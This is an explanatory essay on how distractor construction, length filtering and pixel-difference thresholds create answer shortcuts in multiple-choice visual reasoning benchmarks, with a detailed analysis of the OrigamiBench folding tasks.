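# How distractor construction and length filtering can create shortcuts in multiple-choice benchmarks for vision-language models

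## How a multiple-choice visual reasoning test is built and how it can leak its answers

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and a projector converts those features into a form a language model can use. The language model processes them along with the question and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

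Developers compare vision-language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks use multiple choice because a program can mark a letter far more easily than a free answer. But this format shows the model the correct answer alongside a few wrong options, called distractors. Any regular difference between the correct option and the distractors can become a shortcut that lets the model choose correctly more often than chance without the reasoning that the test should measure.

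### An item from start to finish

A multi-step visual question usually begins as a sequence of states. In an invented example, a three-by-three tray holds a red tile in the top-left corner, a blue tile in the centre and a green tile in the bottom-right corner. A program makes four moves: red one cell right, blue one down, green one up, red one down. The model receives a picture of the starting tray and a written list of the moves, and must pick the picture of the final tray.

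| Option | Red | Blue | Green | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | centre | bottom left | middle right | correct picture with blue displaced |
| B | top middle | centre | bottom right | the tray after the first move |
| C | centre | bottom middle | middle right | correct |
| D | centre | bottom middle | top right | correct picture with green displaced |

A and D are near-miss distractors, which the program made by changing one small thing in the correct option, C. B comes from the same sequence. Both methods are easy to use and produce plausible pictures, but they also introduce cues. Because A and D are variations on C, C is the central option, the one that differs least, in total, from the others. B shows a tray with only one tile out of its starting place. If the designer also applies a length cutoff, say by dropping every sequence with fewer than four moves, a model familiar with the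 benchmark can discard B because it looks too much like the start.

This item has a worse fault that is easy to miss. Tracking the green tile alone rules out every option except A and C, and tracking the blue tile as well leaves only C. A solver can ignore the red tile's two moves, so a question that the benchmark would list as a four-step problem takes only two steps.

Before release, a distinctness check compares the rendered pictures and rejects any distractor that is identical or too similar to another option. Without this check, some items would have two correct answers. However, a strict check might reject A and D, and replacing them with pictures that look nothing like C would make the question easier. If the program finds no acceptable replacement, it discards the whole item. The retention rate is the share of candidate questions that pass all filters.

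Finally, the program shuffles the options, labels them with letters, adds an instruction, and compares the model's letter with the answer key. Shuffling matters most when a language model wrote the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that such models place correct answers unevenly among the option positions, in both visual and text questions.

### Leaks and skews

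Two faults in this process are often confused. A leak lets a model find the answer without the intended reasoning, while a skew makes the surviving items easier or harder than the population they represent. The length cutoff in the tray example can cause both, because it lets a model rule out B and leaves puzzles with more moves than average. Repairing the leak would not fix the skew. With perfect distractors, a benchmark of long sequences would measure performance on those sequences well but provide little evidence about performance on short ones.

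In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) cleaned 18 existing benchmarks. Models given only the text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on the college-level MMMU. This is a leak whether the answers came from the wording or from general knowledge, because these tests are supposed to require the image. Yuan and colleagues then removed items that models could answer from the text, items that twelve models nearly always got right with the image, and items with faulty answer keys or scoring. This left 31.2% of the 23,250 items, ranging from 15.7% of MMMU to 96.0% of ZeroBench, and average scores fell by 20.3%.

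Yuan and colleagues interpret the drop in scores as a sign that the deleted items had obscured the models' true performance. Some of the drop follows from the deletion rule itself. Removing items that models solve more than 90% of the time lowers the average whether or not those items leak their answers, and 4,954 of the 15,988 deleted items were removed for that reason.

A cleaning procedure in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) shows a stronger skew. It deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions on three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. A fair sample of the original questions would not cause such a drop. The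 procedure keeps only the questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone. It also removes sound questions, since at least one of three independent random guessers would be right on 49% of five-option questions. Asadi and colleagues accept that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

### Correcting for chance

The chance level is the accuracy of uniform random guessing: one divided by the number of options, so 50% with two options and 25% with four. Raw accuracies on tasks with different numbers of options therefore do not compare directly. The usual remedy is to rescale them:

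$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

A model with 70% accuracy on a two-option task scores (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40, the same as a model with 55% accuracy on a four-option task, (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. A score of zero is what random guessing would get on average, one is a perfect score, and a negative score is worse than guessing. *SITE* (2025), a benchmark of spatial questions with varying numbers of options, scores models this way, and *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) applies the same measure to its multiple-choice scores.

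The formula assumes that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives the formula. But real test-takers also rule options out. A model that can discard one distractor per item and has to guess among the rest gets a quarter of the items right with five options, a third with four and half with three. Its corrected scores are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.25, so the same small ability looks four times as large with three options as with five.

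*Spatial-IQ* (2026) reports such a rise on its object-counting task. Claude's corrected score went from 0.000 with five options to 0.178 with four and 0.237 with three, and the scores of GPT, Gemini and Qwen also rose. Whatever caused the rise, the correction gives every test the same zero point but does not remove the difference in difficulty.

### Taking away part of the question

A partial-input test runs a model with part of the question removed, to see what the rest gives away. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) sets out the original method, in which researchers train a new model from scratch on the reduced questions and then test it on reduced questions. Today they more often take a finished model and leave something out of the prompt. That is cheaper, but it can miss regularities that a model would pick up only by training on the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues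 trained a small text-only model on the questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it outscored every frontier model in the comparison, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. (Researchers can also train such a probe on part of the test set and try it on the remainder.)

In an options-only test, the model sees only the answer options. In the tray example, it could still look for the central option. The most careful recent test of this kind uses no pictures. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option items from the Ukrainian examination for judges. With the question hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.383, against a chance level of 0.25. It chose the correct option in all eight random orderings on 1,419 items, while guessing would achieve this on about 0.2 items on average. Picking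 the longest option scores only 0.278, so length explains little. Ovcharov attributes the result to plausibility, because the correct option tends to read like real law.

Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku could guess. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 0.204 from the options alone, while GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 0.515. A low options-only score therefore shows only that the tested model, and perhaps weaker ones, cannot reliably guess the answers from the options.

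**Question and options, no image.** In a blind test, the model gets everything except the image or video. In the tray example, it still sees the list of moves. Green moves up, so it cannot end in the bottom row. This rules out option B and leaves a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example, a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where "gray" is a likely answer even without the image.

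Asadi and colleagues ran blind tests on four frontier models and six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This figure includes answers guessed correctly by chance. On the four-option questions of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63%. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.68 and 0.31, and the share drops to 45%, which is still high for a test of vision. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when given only the question, so a blind test that discloses the missing image may understate the leak.

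Some benchmarks hold up better. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open-weight models answered the basic questions with 40–69% accuracy when they had the image and 5–9% when they did not. Accuracy also fell on reworded versions of the basic questions, but the paper treats this as weak evidence because the new wording might just be harder, whereas withholding the image leaves the wording unchanged.

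Giving a model the image and options without the question tests whether one option suits the picture better than the others. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, ran this test on PoVisLE, a benchmark of Polish language and culture. They scored the multiple-choice items by circular evaluation, in which the model answers once for every rotation of the options and gets credit only if it is right each time. Random guessing passes a four-option item once in 256 tries on average, and the random baseline for all the multiple-choice items, which have two to eight options, was 0.38%. Without the question, six leading model configurations scored 39.5–56.0%, only 5 to 17 percentage points less than with it. Without the image, they scored 4.4–29.1%.

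These figures are striking because Kołos and colleagues had used the same test while writing the items and had revised those that models solved too often. They suggest that some options fit the image better than others and that some distractors are implausible, and they note that circular evaluation does not stop a model from eliminating such distractors. The test also has a limit, because a model may succeed by inferring the missing question, which need not mean the item is flawed. If the options under a photograph of a town hall are four town names, the question is easy to guess, but the model still has to recognise the building.

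Above-chance accuracy in any of these tests proves that a shortcut to the answer exists, but not that a model uses it when given the full question. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models given the full input correctly answered most of a set of edited items that were designed to make partial-input models fail. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds wide gaps between full and options-only accuracy on school and college questions, which suggests that the models do use the question there. On a graduate-level set, the gap was small for some models, so they may be relying on the shortcut.

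A chance-level score on a partial-input test also doesn't rule out shortcuts. A model can solve the tray question by following only two of the three tiles. No partial-input test would find this shortcut, because it requires the picture, the moves and the options together. Finding it requires checking how the distractors differ from the answer.

### Letters, positions and brackets

Designers often make each letter correct equally often, so a model that always answers "A" scores exactly at chance. But shuffling the options doesn't change their content, so an option whose content is central among the choices stays central whatever its letter.

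Ovcharov separates letter preference from the use of content by placing the correct option in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignores content and picks letters with fixed probabilities, its accuracy for each slot equals its probability of choosing that letter. The four probabilities add up to one, so the mean accuracy is 25% however strongly the model favors one letter. Any mean accuracy above 25% comes from content. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" on 92% of the filtered items and scored 0.292 with options only. This is weak evidence of a leak, because "A" was correct more often than the other letters and the model's letter preference alone would have produced a score of 0.287. For GPT-5.6, an excess of 0.265 remained after the same correction.

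Distributing correct answers evenly across positions does not remove a model's preference for certain positions. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, balanced the positions and varied how closely the distractors resembled the correct description. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an older open model, spread its answers evenly on easy items, but on hard items with very similar options it chose "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was correct. Distractors that closely resemble the correct answer make a question more demanding, but they may also make the score depend more on answer position.

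Models from 2026 still change their answers when the options are reordered, though more capable models generally do so less. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, put the options of each question in six different orders and measured the share of questions on which a model changed its choice at least once. This share was 9% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 79% for the smallest Qwen model. Some of these changes are random variation, since a model can answer differently even when the order stays the same. In a control with two Gemini models on one text benchmark, the order accounted for about 51–75% of the changes.

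The formatting of the options can also affect scores. Rosenthal and colleagues tested 48 combinations of labels (capitals, lowercase letters or numerals), brackets around the labels, and separators between options, using circular evaluation to control for option order. The ranking of the seven models often changed. On V\*Bench, a test with high-resolution images, GPT-5.2-mini's score ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. One cause is that some models' tokenizers merge a bracket and a letter into one token, so the bare letter the model should answer with never appears in its input. This formatting is the same for every option, so it doesn't leak the answer, but it can produce a four-point difference between two models.

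## Origami folding: minimum sequence lengths and distractors from the same sequence

Origami suits a test of multi-step visual reasoning because each fold acts on the result of the one before, and a program can draw every stage between the blank sheet and the finished shape. *OrigamiBench* (Agarwal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 366 designs from a public collection, ranging from a traditional sailboat to dragons and beetles. Each design comes as a crease pattern, a drawing of the flat sheet that shows where the creases lie and which way the paper bends at each one. In the interactive part of the benchmark, the model adds creases to a blank sheet and tries to reach a target shape. The other part is multiple choice and includes nearly identical questions with distractors from different sources, so comparing the results shows fairly directly how much the source matters.

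In Task 1, the model gets front and back views of a partly folded sheet and must choose which of several candidate pictures shows the result of exactly one more fold, which the prompt does not specify. In Task 2, the prompt gives the fold as an expression in a small programming language that uses coordinates on the original sheet. It also includes worked examples of such expressions with before-and-after pictures, but not the language's grammar.

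| Task | Fold given? | Source of the distractors | Four-option questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | other designs | 366 |
| 1b | no | the same folding sequence | 255 |
| 2a | yes | late states of other sequences | 173 |
| 2b | yes | the same folding sequence | 173 |

A further version, Task 2c, makes its distractors by editing the fold expression.

### Why 111 designs drop out

A question with *n* options from one sequence needs *n* + 1 different states: the input, the correct next state and *n* − 1 distractors. Four options therefore require a sequence of at least five states, and eight options require at least nine. Task 1a needs only two states from the design in question because its distractors come from elsewhere, so Agarwal and colleagues have 366 questions for Task 1a, 255 for Task 1b and 243 for a version of Task 1b with eight options. This length cutoff follows from the source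 of the distractors and was not chosen to set the difficulty. Any benchmark that fills its options with different states from one sequence will have a similar cutoff.

The cutoff removes 111 designs, or 30%, and some of them are not among the simplest. Agarwal and colleagues grade each design by the number of vertices and edges in its crease pattern. Only 102 designs have 300 or fewer, so at least nine of the removed designs have more than 300. A sequence of four states contains three folds, and three ordinary folds divide a sheet into at most eight regions, far too few for a crease pattern of that size. For those designs, the program that computed the folding sequence must have stopped early or counted many creases as one step.

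That program, Creasy, works out the steps from the crease pattern. *Generating Folding Sequences from Crease Patterns of Flat Foldable Origami* (Akitaya, Mitani and colleagues, 2013) describes one way to do this. The method unfolds the finished model by simplifying the crease pattern, either by removing a single path of creases or by applying a rewriting rule that undoes a more complex manoeuvre in one step. Often more than one simplification is possible, so the output is a graph with several routes between the flat sheet and the final form. If Creasy faces similar choices, the number of states in a sequence depends partly on the route it takes, and a design could pass or fail the cutoff for reasons largely unrelated to how hard it is to fold.

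### Do the missing designs explain the drop?

Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 96.2% on Task 1a and 43.4% on Task 1b. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that current models match visual patterns and have little grasp of what a fold does. But Task 1b changes the distractors and also removes the short sequences. If the model had done especially well on the short sequences, removing them would lower its score even if the distractors had stayed the same.

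For this model, simple arithmetic rules that out. A score of 96.2% on 366 questions means about 14 errors. In the worst case, all 14 fall on the 255 designs that both tasks share, which leaves 241 correct answers, or 94.5%. The missing designs can therefore account for less than two points of a 53-point drop. (This assumes that the two tasks start from the same step of each shared design, which the construction rules do not state.)

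The same bound is too loose to be useful for a model with a mid-range score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older and smaller model, scored 51.4% on Task 1a, or about 188 correct answers. Its accuracy on the 255 shared designs could be anywhere from 30% (77 correct), if it got all 111 missing designs right, to 74% (188 correct), if it got them all wrong. Its Task 1b score of 31.0% is just inside this range, so the missing designs could in principle explain its whole drop, although that would take an extreme coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues could settle this by reporting Task 1a scores on the shared designs alone.

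The number of questions is also in some doubt. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 93.89% on the eight-option version of Task 1a, which matches 369 correct answers out of 393 but no whole number out of 366. An earlier version of the paper lists 393 questions for Task 1a and 352 for Task 1b. With those numbers, the worst case for Qwen3-VL-32B becomes 95.7%, which doesn't change the conclusion for that model. If the 352 questions cover a subset of the same material, the range for Qwen2.5-VL-7B shrinks to 46–57%, and the missing questions could no longer explain its drop to 31.0%.

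Adding distractors barely changed Qwen3-VL-32B's chance-corrected score on same-sequence questions, which was 0.25 with four options and 0.23 with eight (32.9% before correction). GPT-5.4's eight-option accuracy fell from 89.1% with unrelated distractors to 22.6% with same-sequence ones, where guessing gives 12.5%. It is unclear why Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.0% on the eight-option version of Task 1a, about 20 points higher than with four options, since extra distractors should only make a question harder. Until someone explains this, the weaker models' Task 1a scores are unreliable evidence.

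### Picking the nearest picture

The drop suggests that much of the success on Task 1a came from the correct option's resemblance to the input. A single fold usually leaves much of the paper unchanged, while a picture of a different design can differ in every respect. A solver that ignores folding and picks the option most similar to the input should therefore do very well on Task 1a.

In Task 1b, if the visual distance between two states grows with the number of folds between them, at the same rate in both directions, then the next and previous states are equally near to the input. Such a solver would therefore answer correctly when the previous state is not among the options, and would have to choose at random between the two when it is.

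For an input in the middle of a sequence of *N* states, setting aside the input and the correct answer leaves *N* − 2 states. Three distractors drawn at random from these include the previous state with probability

$$P(\text{previous state among the distractors}) = \frac{3}{N-2}$$

| States in the sequence | Previous state is an option | Accuracy of the nearest-picture rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
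| 9 | 43% | 79% |
| 20 | 17% | 92% |

Under this assumption, longer sequences make easier questions, because most random distractors lie far from the input and the one close rival is rarely among the options. Raising the minimum length to make the test harder would therefore have the opposite effect, at least for this solver. With eight options, the probability that the rival appears becomes 7 / (*N* − 2), which is 100% at nine states and 39% at 20.

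The scores on Task 1b do not fit the rule, however. Of the 255 designs with enough states for four options, 243 have at least nine, so a nearest-picture solver should score around 80% or more, but the best open model scored 43.4%. Perhaps the models can tell one design from another but cannot judge small differences between stages of the same design. The assumption that states fewer steps apart look more alike may also be wrong. Folding a sheet in half changes its outline far more than a dozen small folds near the end, so a state several steps away can look closer to the input than the correct one. Some stages may look identical, because a fold can be hidden inside the origami and the construction rules given for Task 1 include no check that the states look different.

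This is easy to measure, but Agarwal and colleagues report no nearest-picture baseline. They already score the interactive task partly by how much two silhouettes overlap, and applying the same measure to the input and each option would show how often the correct option is the nearest. CLIP, a widely used image encoder, may be of little use for separating two stages of the same figure, because it barely separated different categories when they tried it without extra training. Its average similarity was 0.88 for origami of the same category and 0.86 for origami of different categories.

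### Unrelated distractors in other origami tests

Unrelated distractors do not always make a question easy. *GamiBench* (2026) draws on the same public collection as OrigamiBench, but it shows a flat crease pattern and asks for the matching picture of a folded three-dimensional model. The distractors are three random pictures, and a fifth option states that the fold is impossible. Five people reviewed every question for duplicates, mirrored folds, ambiguous pictures and uneven difficulty. On the questions with valid crease patterns, GPT-5 scored 64.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 27.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a close relative of the latter, scored 95.7% on Task 1a of OrigamiBench. The gap has no single cause because the tests differ in several ways. One difference is that a crease pattern looks nothing like the folded model, so picking the option that looks most like the input helps little.

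In the pattern prediction task of *ORIGAMISPACE* (2025), the model sees a crease pattern and chooses the name of the finished shape. Three origami enthusiasts wrote three wrong names for each of 350 patterns, following three rules. A wrong shape had to be easy to tell apart from the right one. It could not be a variation on the same idea, so a lion could not be a distractor for a cat. It also had to be something a person could plausibly get by misreading the pattern, as when leaving out a few creases turns a boat into a hat.

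These rules avoid the main danger of same-sequence distractors, which is that two options may look almost the same. They also mean that a wrong answer gives information about the model's error, at least where the annotators managed to satisfy the third rule. But the second rule may introduce a cue, because it requires each distractor to differ in kind from the correct answer but not from the other distractors. For a crane, the guidelines suggest a box, a boat and a star as distractors. The crane is the only animal, so a solver that picks the odd one out gets it right without looking at the crease pattern. How often this helps depends on the full set of options, and an options-only test would measure it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 42.7% on this task, against 51.2% for people recruited online and 98.5% for origami experts, so any such cue does not make the task easy.

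Another task in *ORIGAMISPACE* avoids the need for a long minimum sequence length. The model sees the steps of a folding sequence in shuffled order and chooses the correct order from a list. The distractors are wrong orders of the same pictures. Even three pictures can be arranged in six ways, so sequences too short for Task 1b would still provide enough orders for four options. The drawback is that partial knowledge is more useful. In the paper's illustration, the correct order is 1-2-3-4 and one distractor is 4-1-2-3, so recognising the first stage is enough to rule out that distractor. People recruited online scored 88.5% on this task and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.5%.

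### Starting at the fourth step

Task 2 of OrigamiBench applies a second kind of length cutoff, to steps within a sequence. Agarwal and colleagues used only the fourth step and later ones, because the first few states of a folded sheet are often visually simple. They report 173 questions from the 68 sequences that have at least four steps. Tasks 2a and 2b use the same 173 inputs, fold expressions and correct answers, so the missing-designs problem of Task 1 does not arise here.

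Two of the three models scored higher with same-sequence distractors (Task 2b) than with unrelated ones (Task 2a). One scored 56.9% on Task 2b and 49.3% on Task 2a, and the other scored 69.2% and 61.0%. With 173 questions, the standard error of each difference is about five points if the two scores are treated as independent, so either gap could be due to chance. But switching to same-sequence distractors lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 53 points in Task 1, and no comparable drop occurred in Task 2.

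Agarwal and colleagues attribute the models' performance on Task 2b to the fold expression, which lets a model tell apart states that look alike. This plausibly explains why models do better on Task 2b than on Task 1b, where they have no expression, but it probably doesn't explain why they do better on 2b than on 2a, because both tasks supply the expression. To explain that difference, the expression would have to help much more with distractors from the same sequence than with distractors from other sequences, enough to outweigh the advantage that unrelated distractors gave in Task 1.

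The construction rules suggest another explanation. A sequence of exactly four steps has five states: the blank sheet and the result of each fold. The only eligible question uses the third result as the input and the fourth as the correct answer. Task 2b avoids offering the input as an option whenever it can, so the three distractors must be the blank sheet and the results of the first two folds. A solver can find the answer by picking the most folded option, without reading the expression or looking at the input.

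The same rule works for the last step of any sequence, because every other state comes earlier. Each of the 68 sequences has one last step, which passes the cutoff because it is the fourth or later. So 68 of the 173 questions, or 39%, should be about last steps. The rule also works on some of the other questions, when none of the three distractors comes from later in the sequence.

It is possible to work out how often this happens. Take a sequence of *T* steps and a question about step *k*. Apart from the input and the correct answer, there are *T* − 1 states, of which *k* − 1 come before the input. The most folded option is correct if all three distractors come from this earlier group:

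$$P(\text{rule is right at step } k) = \frac{\binom{k-1}{3}}{\binom{T-1}{3}}$$

For the first three steps the probability is zero, because there are fewer than three earlier states to choose from. The probabilities for all the steps add up to *T* / 4, so if a benchmark tested every step, the rule would be right on 25% of the *T* questions, which is exactly chance. Dropping the first three steps removes three questions on which the rule always fails and keeps all those on which it can succeed.

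| Steps in the sequence | Accuracy if every step is tested | Accuracy from the fourth step on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 25% | 40% |
| 12 | 25% | 33% |

The cutoff thus creates the shortcut, which works best on short sequences. Task 2 has 173 questions from 68 sequences, or about 2.5 per sequence, so its sequences average only about 5.5 steps. Together they have 173 + 3 × 68 = 377 steps, so the rule should be right on about 377 / 4 ≈ 94 questions. That is 54% of the 173, close to the 56.9% that one of the models scored. The closeness may be a coincidence, and it does not show that the model used the rule. But because the rule alone should do nearly as well, a score of 56.9% on Task 2b is no evidence that a model can read a fold expression.

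This rule should not help in Task 2a. To avoid trivial distractors, Agarwal and colleagues took only sufficiently late states from the other sequences, though they do not say how late. These distractors are about as folded as the correct answer, and some may be more folded. A model that tends to pick heavily folded options would score higher on Task 2b but no higher, or even lower, on Task 2a. That difference could offset the usual advantage of unrelated distractors and produce the pattern in the scores.

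Two details make the 54% less certain. First, turning the paper also counts as a step. If a sequence ends with a turn, the last fold has one later state, which shows the same folded paper from another side, so the most folded option is a tie. Second, the program lengths in the paper imply more than 260 steps from the fourth onward, well above 173. Turns may account for the difference. Task 2c edits the line of the fold, which worked for 172 of the 173 steps, so nearly all of them must be folds. If turns do account for the difference, 68 is an upper limit for the number of last-step questions. If the 173 were a random selection from about 260 steps, the expected accuracy of the rule would be about 45%. The calculation also assumes that the blank sheet is one of the available states and that distractors are drawn uniformly at random.

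A solver that looks at the input can do better still, because the correct answer in a same-sequence question is always the least folded option that is more folded than the input. If it can put the pictures in order, it can answer every question in Task 2b without the expression, except where turns cause ties. The same method would solve Task 1b, where it is closer to the intended task, although ordering stages is still easier than working out what a particular fold does. The low scores on Task 1b suggest that models order stages poorly when the sequences are long. They may do better in Task 2b, where the options can include a blank sheet and a sheet with a single fold.

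All of this is inference from the construction rules, since Agarwal and colleagues report no options-only test. Two partial checks could use the existing questions: scoring the last-step questions separately would show whether they raise the average on Task 2b, and removing the fold expression would show how much of the Task 2b score depends on reading it. The existing sequences could also supply every question with at least one distractor from later in the sequence than the correct answer, so that the most folded option would never be right. But last steps have no later states, so this would remove up to 68 of the 173 questions, and a solver that knew the new rule could always discard the most folded option.

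## Origami folding: distractors made by editing the fold and checked by rendering

Task 2c of OrigamiBench uses the same 173 folds as Tasks 2a and 2b, and the model again sees the input and the fold expression. A program makes each distractor by changing the expression and applying the changed fold to the same input, rather than taking it from an existing folding state. Every option is therefore one step past the input, so picking the most folded option, a rule that should succeed on about half of Task 2b, gives no advantage here. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, built wrong options for simulated physical scenes in the same way, by simulating a different action from the same starting state.

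Scores fell with the new distractors. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, the largest of the three models tested, went from 69.2% on Task 2b to 34.1% on the mixed version of Task 2c, and Qwen3-VL-32B went from 56.9% to 35.4%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited understanding of the specific change to the expression. But losing the most-folded shortcut may explain part of the drop, and a model can also fail because it does not detect how the options differ. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at how the program makes and checks the distractors.

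### From an edited fold to an answer option

The program edits three parts of a fold expression: the two points that define the fold line, the type of fold, and the layers of paper that move. A valley fold bends the paper towards the viewer and a mountain fold bends it away. A fold line on a partly folded sheet may cross several layers, and the folder can bend all of them or only some.

If the fold line runs through (0, 1) and (3, 1) on a 3-by-3 sheet, a point edit might change one coordinate, replace one endpoint, or move the whole line up to (0, 1.5) and (3, 1.5). The program discards edits in which the two points coincide, because they define no line, and edits such as (1, 1) and (2, 1), which define the original line again. A type edit only swaps mountain and valley. A layer edit adds, removes or replaces layers, or picks a new subset of those available. A mixed edit changes one or more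 of the points, type and layers at random.

The folding environment then executes the edited expression and renders the front and back of the result. It rejects physically impossible folds and results that match another option, the input or the correct state. It also rejects any result that matches a fresh replay of the original expression, since a slight difference between the replay and the stored picture could otherwise let in a second correct answer. A layer edit must also change more than 0.5% of the pixels in the front or back view. If the program cannot find enough distractors for a fold, it drops the question.

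| Version | What the program changes | Options | Questions kept out of 173 | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | any combination of points, type and layers | 4 | 172 | 99.4% |
| Point | the fold line | 4 | 172 | 99.4% |
| Type | mountain or valley | 2 | 165 | 95.4% |
| Layer | which layers move | 2 | 9 | 5.2% |

These rules ensure that each distractor is a possible fold and differs from the correct answer, but not that it looks equally natural. A fold in a real design often runs through a corner or along a diagonal, while changing one coordinate may leave a crooked flap, so a solver might do well by picking the neatest picture. Removing the expression from the prompt would test for this. Every option would still be a legitimate result of one fold, but nothing in the prompt would identify the correct one, so a model that still beats chance must be using some cue in the pictures.

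The dataset has 25 folding programs that annotators recorded by hand, 80 that a language model wrote, and 80 built from random folds. The random programs are a natural control because their correct folds are as arbitrary as the edited ones, so neatness should not help identify the answer. Agarwal and colleagues do not report separate scores for the three sources. The point and mix versions may also make the correct answer the central option.

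### What half a percent of the pixels means

Agarwal and colleagues do not state the size of their renderings. In a 512 by 512 image, the threshold would be

$$0.005 \times 512^2 \approx 1{,}311 \text{ pixels},$$

about the area of a 36 by 36 patch. A person would easily notice a new flap of that size on an otherwise unchanged sheet. But the same number of pixels can also be spread along an edge, where it is much harder to see.

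Take a square sheet, white on the front and coloured on the back, drawn 400 pixels wide. A vertical valley fold brings the right-hand side over to the left. If the fold line moves by 1.1 pixels, the right edge of the paper also moves by 1.1 pixels and the free edge of the flap moves by 2.2. Over a height of 400 pixels, these two thin strips add up to 1,320 pixels, just over the threshold. Few people would notice the difference between two such pictures placed side by side. (OrigamiBench applies the 0.5% rule only to layer edits, so a point edit need not change even this much.)

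The framing of the pictures can inflate the count further. According to the prompt for Task 2, images may be scaled, translated or reframed. If the renderer does this separately for each option, an edit that moves one tip of the model could shift the whole drawing by a few pixels and change the pixels along every edge, although the shape is nearly the same. The threshold can also reject differences that are easy to see, such as whether a bird has a beak. A triangular beak 30 pixels wide and 30 high covers 450 pixels, about a third of what the rule requires.

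A study of web pages provides better evidence on how pixel counts relate to what models notice. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed a single style property in a page's code, such as text thickness, and rendered the page before and after. It kept a pair only if pixels changed inside the box around the edited element and nowhere else. The benchmark has 13 types of edit at three sizes, with 100 pairs for each combination. Models must describe the differences in their own words. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 40.7% of the changes. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, from the same family as the models tested on Task 2c, found 5.1%.

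Across the 13 types of edit, the average number of changed pixels was almost uncorrelated with the share of edits that models detected (*r* = −0.08). Models often detected changes of wording and position, which affected few pixels, but missed most changes to the direction of a colour gradient, which affected more. Distances between CLIP image features were also almost uncorrelated with detection (*r* = 0.06). With only 13 data points, the 95% interval around −0.08 runs from about −0.60 to 0.49, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a pixel threshold guarantees visibility.

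Within a single type of edit, however, larger changes are easier to detect. On DiffSpot, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 60.5% of the large edits and 22.7% of the small ones. Gao and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as objects differed more in number, size, speed or duration of movement. A sensible threshold would therefore depend on the type of edit, since 0.5% may be more than enough for one type and far too low for another.

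It would also depend on whether a person or a model is looking. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured the smallest change that people and models can perceive. When they changed the contrast of photographs in small steps, people starting from level 10 noticed a difference after about 2.3 more levels. Nine of 16 open models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, did not change their answers anywhere between levels 10 and 20.

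Newer models still vary widely in how often they miss differences between images. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) asks models to choose the description of a real difference between two images and includes a false option stating that there is none. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose that option on 0.5% of the questions and GPT-5.4 on 5.2%, while smaller models did so on 24.8–43.1%. A distractor that one model can tell apart from the correct answer may therefore look identical to another, and the second model's score would be a poor measure of how well it understands folding.

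### Nine layer questions

The layer version lost 164 of its 173 questions. Agarwal and colleagues explain that changing the layers often makes a fold impossible or leaves the picture almost unchanged. For example, if a sheet is folded in half like a book, with the spine on the left, folding down only the top half of the front cover would tear it from the back cover. Folding a small flap hidden between two larger layers may change nothing on the outside.

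The surviving questions come from the unusual folds for which another choice of layers is both possible and clearly visible. This selection makes the sample unrepresentative but doesn't give away the answers. The layer score covers 5% of the eligible folds, probably those with the most visible consequences. *WorldPrediction* (2025), a benchmark of everyday actions, similarly keeps only samples whose images clearly show a meaningful change.

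It would help to know which rule removed the 164 questions. If most failed because the edited fold was impossible, a lower pixel threshold would recover few of them. If most failed the 0.5% rule, some may have been fair questions about small but visible differences. Impossible folds could also be used in questions that name a set of layers and ask whether the fold can be made, much as GamiBench does.

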